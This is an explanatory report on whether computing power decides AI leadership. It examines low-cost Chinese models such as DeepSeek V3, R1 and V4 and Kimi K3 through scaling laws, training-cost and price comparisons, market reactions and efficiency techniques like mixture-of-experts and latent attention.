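# Low-Cost Chinese AI Models and Whether Computing Power Decides AI Leadership

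## The argument that computing power decides who leads in AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Building and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. US companies design the best of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. The restrictions rest on the argument that AI's capability depends mainly on computing power, or compute, so the country with more of it will lead. But since late 2024 Chinese developers with far fewer chips than their US rivals have released models nearly as capable as the best American ones, often at much lower prices. People still disagree about whether these releases refute the argument, and many of them have a stake in the answer because they sell models, sell chips or work for one of the two governments.

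### Compute, training and inference

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a piece of text, often part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Developers who sell access usually charge by the token.

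Researchers measure compute in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Outsiders can estimate the FLOP of a training run from two figures that developers often publish. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the derivation. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Tracing the error back through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

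C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, which is close enough to the paper's stated budget of 5.76 × 10²³ to be useful.

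Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this formula, roughly 16 times Chinchilla's total. If the model used every parameter for every token, the figure would be about 33 times as high. The formula covers only the main training run, not later training stages, failed runs or experiments. It also leaves out the extra computation that very long texts require.

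Inference skips the error-tracing step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a third of the training rate. Once a developer has served three times as many tokens as it trained on, it has used as much compute to run the model as to train it. Popular models pass that point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites estimates by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of AI computing work even before ChatGPT. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have further increased demand for inference compute. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the performance of these models improves with compute during use as well as during training.

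Most of the Chinese models in the dispute are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run or modify the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the training data and source code may stay private. The leading US models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer or its partners.

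### Scaling laws

The technical case for compute rests on a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, measured in 2020. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. (Strictly, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.) When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power law:

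L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The curve was smooth across eight orders of magnitude, but the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of DeepSeek V4's total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models, not theorems, with slopes that differ from one setting to another.

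Developers might pay ten times as much for an 11 percent drop in loss because small drops have tended to come with large gains in what models can do. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 study, now heads Anthropic, a US developer that competes with the Chinese ones. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrated the pattern with invented figures: a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Usefulness is harder to predict than loss, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that scaling laws do not reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which can improve suddenly.

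Two years after the first study, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been spending their compute badly. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Minimising the sum for a fixed budget of 6ND, they found that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion as the budget grows, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any new compute into size. Chinchilla was trained to test this, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

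A more efficient training method can yield a better model from the same compute. The capability a method gets from each unit of compute is its algorithmic efficiency, and physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. The best ratio of training data to model size also depends on what the developer wants. Chinchilla's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often use far more because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

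### The four premises

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contains the fullest recent statement of the argument. The argument has four premises, and its conclusion depends on all of them.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. More compute yields more capable models. | How far behind the US frontier Chinese models are |
| 2. US developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, and export controls can keep it so. | How large the US compute advantage is; Export controls and whether they slowed Chinese developers |
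| 3. A developer with less compute cannot make up the difference through efficiency or by learning from the leader's models. | What "low cost" means; How Chinese developers reduced the compute they need; Whether algorithmic efficiency can replace compute; Learning from US models by distillation; Whether a compute lead grows when AI does the research |
| 4. The side with the most capable models leads. | What counts as leadership |

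The history of AI, as well as the scaling laws, supports the first premise. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton observed that simple methods able to use more compute had repeatedly overtaken systems built on hand-coded human knowledge. Developers have invested accordingly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that the compute used to train notable systems grew 350 million-fold over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar improved much more slowly, so most of that growth came from buying more chips. Methods also improved over those years, so the trend does not show how much of the progress came from compute.

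The second premise depends on chips being physical goods. A government can count them and stop them at a border, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Published data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. American Compass, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, describes the aim of those controls as "as large of a lead as possible" in total AI compute. That total covers a whole country, but a compute advantage can also be measured between two developers. Export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A country that is badly short of chips overall may still have enough in one company's hands to train one excellent model, so a strong Chinese release does not by itself refute the second premise.

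If the Chinese releases weaken the argument, they weaken its third premise most. Defenders of this premise say that efficiency multiplies compute and cannot replace it. Amodei argues that when a new method halves the cost of a given result, companies spend the same amount or more and build something better. If a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute but uses methods ten times as efficient, it matches the rival's effective compute. The rival regains its tenfold lead once it adopts the same methods. The premise therefore depends on how long that adoption takes and whether the smaller developer can adopt the rival's ideas as easily.

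Anthropic's own account weakens this premise. The company says Chinese models are close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) because of talent, chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or use in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. If that is right, a developer with less compute can stay near the frontier as long as it has access to the leader's models and some of its chips. The premise is then a forecast of what would happen if Washington closed those routes. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, has attacked the paper on different grounds, calling the company's confidence "religious dogma" that is closed to contrary evidence.

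Anthropic itself qualifies the fourth premise. The company ranks model capability above adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, but grants that China could overcome a deficit in capability by spreading slightly weaker models faster. A 2026 analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, goes further. It accepts that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the pursuit of human-level AI mattered, but argues that China is mostly competing in efficiency, adoption and integration. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of whose models other researchers and companies build on.

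### The releases that put the argument in doubt

Models from two Chinese companies prompted most of the debate. DeepSeek is an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.

- Late December 2024: DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model. DeepSeek put the compute bill for its training at about $5.6 million, leaving out earlier research and experiments.
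- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science, at about 4 percent of the price.
- November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from Moonshot AI.
- 24 April 2026: a preview of DeepSeek V4, whose developers put it about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.
- 16 July 2026: Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company concedes that it trails two US models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overall. The weights followed on 27 July.

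R1 split opinion within days. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took it as evidence against the argument, reasoning that a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to invent methods that American engineers, who had plenty of chips, were under no pressure to find. Amodei, along with Lin and Heim, replied that R1 fitted the argument because costs had been falling steeply for years, DeepSeek had plenty of chips, and US companies would use the same savings to train stronger models. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the US research firm Rhodium Group, likewise called algorithmic progress a complement to compute.

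Investors briefly sided with the sceptics. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value between 24 and 27 January 2025, which Taboga reads as a bet that AI would need fewer chips than people had assumed. After K3, Nvidia fell 4.6 percent, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot's, fell 35.1 percent. Taboga attributes the different reaction to K3's close-to-frontier prices, which made it look like another competitor rather than a cheaper way to make AI. Other news also moved markets in both periods, and share prices reflect only what investors believed.

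K3 is also harder than R1 to use as evidence for either side. Moonshot reports that its new design and training methods turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of Kimi K2, which supports critics of the argument. But Moonshot also made K3 the largest open-weight model yet, as a believer in scaling would have advised. Taboga reports that soon after the launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity to serve the model.

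## What "low cost" means

Critics of the compute argument tend to start from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1's price of about 4 percent of o1's. These numbers measure different things. A developer pays for the chip time of the training run that produces the released model and, over several years, for staff, hardware and the research behind that run. Its customers pay a price per token, which the developer can set well above its own costs or below them. What a customer spends on a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. A price shows little about how much compute a model needs unless the seller's profit margin is known.

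### The $5.576 million training run

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) estimated the cost of training by multiplying the hours its chips spent on it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complied with the US export rules of the time. An H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
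|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (turning the text predictor into an assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the dollar figure is a conversion and not a bill that anyone paid. At $4 an hour the same run would have cost $11.2 million. The factual claim is the number of hours, and outsiders can test it with the formula C ≈ 6ND. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

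C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training hours come to 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Each chip therefore performed about 340 trillion operations a second on average.

That rate is plausible. The research group Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), put the H800's peak at 1,500 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit number format that V3 used, so the chips ran at about 23 percent of peak. DeepSeek's hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), describes a faster variant of the H800 with a peak of nearly 2,000 trillion. Measured against that peak, the chips ran at about 17 percent.

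Both percentages are low, which counts against the suspicion that DeepSeek hid chip-hours, because more hours for the same training would mean that each chip worked even more slowly. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and instead asked why the run had taken so long. It attributed the length to V3's chips spending much of their time passing data to one another, a problem that the H800's slower links made worse.

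The check relies on a token count that only DeepSeek knows, although anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights. A developer that understated both tokens and hours could therefore pass. However, Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size, and a second check gave a similar answer. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. V3's low cost is therefore consistent with the scaling laws on which the compute argument is based.

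Three US security agencies have since raised a separate objection, alleging that DeepSeek could understate its costs because it had trained on the outputs of American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

### The spending behind the run

DeepSeek itself said that its figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to find out how much it contributes. According to Epoch AI, the figure also omits staff and administration costs.

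The figure for R1 is even easier to misread. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, puts the cost of this stage at $294,000, or 147,000 hours on H800 chips at the same $2 an hour. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented that sum as the cost of the whole model. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

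Before DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure, Epoch AI had estimated a cost of about $1 million from technical details in the first R1 paper, but warned that it had to guess how many answers the model attempted at each step. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, took the lack of information about compute in that paper as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted.

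The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total resources comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also used them for trading. Patel and colleagues put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, but they were confident only that hardware spending had passed $500 million. Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers because the detailed model behind them is a commercial product. OODAloop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same analysis, gives the server cost as $1.3 billion.

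Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong", and it is wrong as a figure for what V3 cost to develop. But their estimate does not contradict DeepSeek's count of chip-hours. The V3 run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and SemiAnalysis attributes roughly 50,000 chips to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so the run needed about 4 percent of them. The rest were available for experiments, serving users and High-Flyer's trading. One of V3's main efficiency techniques took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues, and used chip time that the $5.576 million does not include.

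The larger figure therefore matters more for the third premise of the compute argument, that a developer with less compute cannot make up the difference. V3 shows that a developer can train a strong model on about 2,000 chips once it knows how, but a company that owned only 2,000 chips might not have been able to work out the method.

How DeepSeek's total spending compared with that of US developers is less clear. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's January 2025 claim that it was "not so different". Amodei had an interest in saying so, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's success did not undermine export controls. US spending has risen sharply since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending was about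 six times SemiAnalysis's early-2025 estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers.

### V3 against other training runs

V3's $5.576 million should be compared with the cost of other final training runs. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By these estimates, V3 cost between a thirty-fourth and a fourteenth as much as those models.

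Some of that difference comes from how the costs were calculated. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and rates it no better than V3. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost $62 million, not $170 million. That lowers the cost ratio from 30 to 11, the same as the ratio of chip-hours. An elevenfold saving is still remarkable, especially on chips with slower links between them.

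US developers also trained models in few hours once they tried. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects what several developers have disclosed:

| Model | Released | Reported chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | December 2024 | 2.788 million (H800) |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | about 6 million (H200) |

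These models differ in quality and the chips differ in speed, so the table cannot be used to rank the developers by efficiency. It does show that a US company had trained a reasoning model in fewer chip-hours within eight months of V3.

Amodei went further and denied that V3 was unusually cheap for its date. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his calculation. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, which he estimated would lower its expected cost by a further factor of two. He concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as US models from a year earlier.

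The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Amodei had disclosed a new figure, the rough cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, which fits that description. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3's saving was smaller than the trend predicted.

But the result depends heavily on which US model is the baseline. Applying Amodei's fourfold trend to GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, gives an expected cost of about $7 million, close to V3's. Applying it to Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only five months before V3, gives about $35 million even at $2 an hour, or six times what DeepSeek reported. V3 was a large advance on Meta's methods but, if Amodei's figures are right, cost roughly what one would expect with Anthropic's. His figures are hard to check because he published no breakdown of Sonnet's cost, and the factor of two for V3's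 lower quality was his own judgement. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached a similar view. It guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US developers in software efficiency.

Amodei also conceded that DeepSeek was the first company to demonstrate the expected savings. Keeping up with the trend is an achievement for a developer with fewer chips, and it is some evidence against the view that a chip shortage will slow improvements in methods.

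### Falling costs and the date of a comparison

The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

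Other estimates vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a decline of five to ten times a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of nine to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. All of these estimates measure the cost of running models. Amodei applied his fourfold trend to training, so the 13-fold figure does not prove him wrong. Because running costs fall so quickly, a price comparison needs to include the date of the prices.

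CAISI, a US government testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as the best US model did eight months earlier. At 13-fold a year, the cost of that level of performance should have fallen by a factor of about 5.5 over those eight months. If a Chinese model matches a US model eight months older at a fifth of the price, the saving therefore reflects the general trend, and US developers' newer small models may offer it too. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes from this that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to.

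Meanwhile, the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). Both trends can hold because developers spend their savings on larger training runs.

### Price per token

R1's launch price was $0.55 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $2.19 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Taboga lists o1 at $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. The two models came out four months apart, and the general trend of 13-fold a year would explain a difference of only about 2.5-fold over that time.

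Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins. OpenAI had almost no competition in reasoning models and charged far more than its costs, while DeepSeek charged little more than its own. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was making no money on its service in order to win customers. R1 also looked so cheap partly because people compared it with the most expensive alternative. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model Google had released a month before R1, was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the few benchmarks Google reported.

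Open weights limit how far a model's price can exceed the cost of running it. Anyone can rent chips and serve R1, so, as Taboga observes, its price depends on chip rental rates rather than one seller's decision. A closed model's price has no such limit, and outsiders can only guess how much of it is profit.

### Cost per task

Reasoning models differ greatly in how much they write before answering, so token prices can mislead even when they reflect costs. A customer's bill for a task is roughly:

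cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

A model that costs half as much per token saves no money if it uses twice as many tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions, which wastes tokens.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Department of Commerce, measured the whole bill for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. To find a fair US rival, the centre excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 or charged much more per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini remained, which CAISI rated about as capable. The list prices did not settle which was cheaper:

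| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has recently read (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

CAISI then compared the cost of using the two models on tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Two other benchmarks were excluded for technical reasons. This is a demanding test for DeepSeek because the selection rule picked its toughest US competitor on price. V4's advantage was modest, far smaller than the 27-fold difference between R1 and o1.

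CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and its publicity has reflected that. In September 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models lagged on both performance and cost. It based the cost claim on one US model that was 35 percent cheaper on average than DeepSeek V3.1 at a similar level of performance. The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's 2026 finding in DeepSeek's favour is more credible because CAISI had reason to favour US models.

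Kimi K3 shows how far list prices and bills can diverge. Taboga gives the prices at its launch in July 2026, along with what it cost to run each model through the Intelligence Index, a fixed set of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (US) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
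| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (US) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the full set of tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, roughly twice the median for other models, and at $15 per million those tokens made up about four-fifths of its testing cost. Testing K3 cost 35 percent less than testing Opus 4.8, which scored about the same. K3 was also the slowest of the six models, at less than half the speed of Fable 5 or Sol.

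The cheapest model in the table is American. Grok 4.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 both scored somewhat below K3 and cost between a quarter and a third as much to test. Prices in mid-2026 therefore depended more on how close a model was to the frontier than on its country of origin. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the table describes the market only as it was at K3's launch.

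Fixed tests may understate what businesses can save, since many jobs do not need a frontier model. Osmonbekov quotes a co-founder of Larridin, which tracks how firms use AI, as saying that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models. Nobody outside Larridin can check the figure, and it does not show who would pay to redo the other 25 percent. Some customers still find the savings large enough to switch. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

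### How investors read R1 and K3

Share prices offer a rough record of which kind of cost news investors thought they had received. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the days around each release:

| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
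| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but chip companies lost the most after R1 and Chinese developers lost the most after K3. This fits Taboga's view that R1 was news about demand for chips and K3 was news about a competitor. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent also build open-weight models, but they earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares barely moved.

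Taboga does not claim this proves that the releases caused the falls. Choosing the dates involved some judgement, and companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also marking down chip shares generally, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Some of this news may have pushed prices up, so he warns against treating the falls even as upper limits on the releases' effect. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December and released R1 a week before Nvidia's fall, so investors seem to have reacted at least as much to the attention the models were getting as to new facts about their cost.

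If they were betting that cheaper AI would need fewer chips, they were wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year before. Taboga sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Revenue also grew because customers were moving to reasoning models and to agents that carry out long tasks, both of which use far more tokens per job.

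## How Chinese developers reduced the compute they need

DeepSeek's V3 trained in about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, and no single technique explains the difference. DeepSeek combined techniques that save arithmetic with others that save memory or traffic between chips, and Moonshot later added its own. The best evidence for a technique is a controlled comparison between two models that differ only in that technique. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence, because better data may account for part of the gain. Most published figures of both kinds come from the developers themselves.

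All of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (7,168 in V3) and passes the list through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In all but its first three layers, V3 has 257 small networks instead, called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router chooses eight of the other 256:

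1. The router gives each expert a score, s = sigmoid(u · e), where u is the token's list of numbers and e is a list that the model has learned for that expert.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores.

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes about one-eighteenth as many operations as training a dense model of the same size. A dense model of that size would probably be more capable, so the saving at equal capability is smaller.

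Llama 3.1 405B is a more useful comparison. It is a dense model that uses 11 times as many parameters per token as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 61.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against Llama's 49.0 percent, and scored higher on most other benchmarks. But it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, needing 0.548 bits per byte against Llama's 0.542. These results reflect all the differences between the two models, including their training data. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its data, which probably helped V3 with the mathematics problems.

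Moonshot tested the number of experts more directly. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), its researchers found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss when training compute stayed the same. The company has since pushed the idea much further than DeepSeek did with V3:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 8 of 256 |
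| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) | 8 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 16 of 896 |

Routing saves operations but not memory, because the chips must hold every expert when any token may be routed to it. K3 also performs more than three times as many operations per token as K2, and would perform even more if its experts worked at full width. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how K3 first shrinks each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which halves the size of each expert.

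If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

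DeepSeek ran a controlled comparison of the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. With the bias method, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 70.7 to 74.5 percent, but the score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In a smaller experiment, a penalty did just as well as the bias when it balanced the experts across a whole batch of text rather than within every passage. The gain therefore seems to come from letting experts specialise, which either method can allow. K3 uses a third method, which Moonshot AI calls Quantile Balancing. It calculates each bias directly from the spread of the scores used to choose experts, instead of adjusting it step by step.

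### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves memory when a model is running. For every token, attention computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes their values, weighted by how well each token's key matches the query. V3 does this in 128 parallel "heads" of 128 numbers each. The system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

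With standard attention, every layer would store this many numbers per token:

2 × 128 heads × 128 numbers = 32,768

MLA stores a compressed summary instead. It multiplies the token's list h by a learned matrix to get a short list c of 512 numbers, and derives the keys and values from c when it needs them:

c = W_down h, keys = W_K c, values = W_V c

Another 64 numbers record the token's position. The total is 576, about 57 times fewer than with standard attention. If each number takes two bytes, the saving over V3's 61 layers is:

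| | Standard attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token per layer | 32,768 | 576 |
| Memory per token | 4.0 megabytes | 0.07 megabytes |
| Memory for a text of 128,000 tokens | 512 gigabytes | 9 gigabytes |

An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The data a model stores while processing one user's long text would fill more than six H800s with standard attention, but about a ninth of one with multi-head latent attention (MLA), so the same chips can serve many more users at once.

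However, many developers had already stopped using standard attention. In 2023, Google researchers published grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A common version, which *DeepSeek-V4* uses as its baseline, has eight sets and stores 2,048 numbers per token per layer, 3.6 times as many as MLA.

DeepSeek reports that MLA performs about as well as standard attention. In a technical primer on K3, SemiAnalysis explained that the usual way of running MLA speeds up text generation but adds computation when the model processes its input. That suits reasoning models, which generate a lot of text, better than agents, which mostly process input.

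### Training in 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained models using 16-bit numbers when V3 came out. Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of the multiplications that make up most of training and cuts memory use. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run.

DeepSeek dealt with two sources of error, the first of which was outliers. Before converting a group of numbers to 8 bits, the system scales them to fit the available range, so a single very large number can push the others close to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an outlier could affect only its own group or block.

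The second problem was a weakness in Hopper chips such as the H100 and H800, which keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up thousands of 8-bit products. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek found a maximum error of nearly 2 percent, so its software moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. V3 also kept its most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

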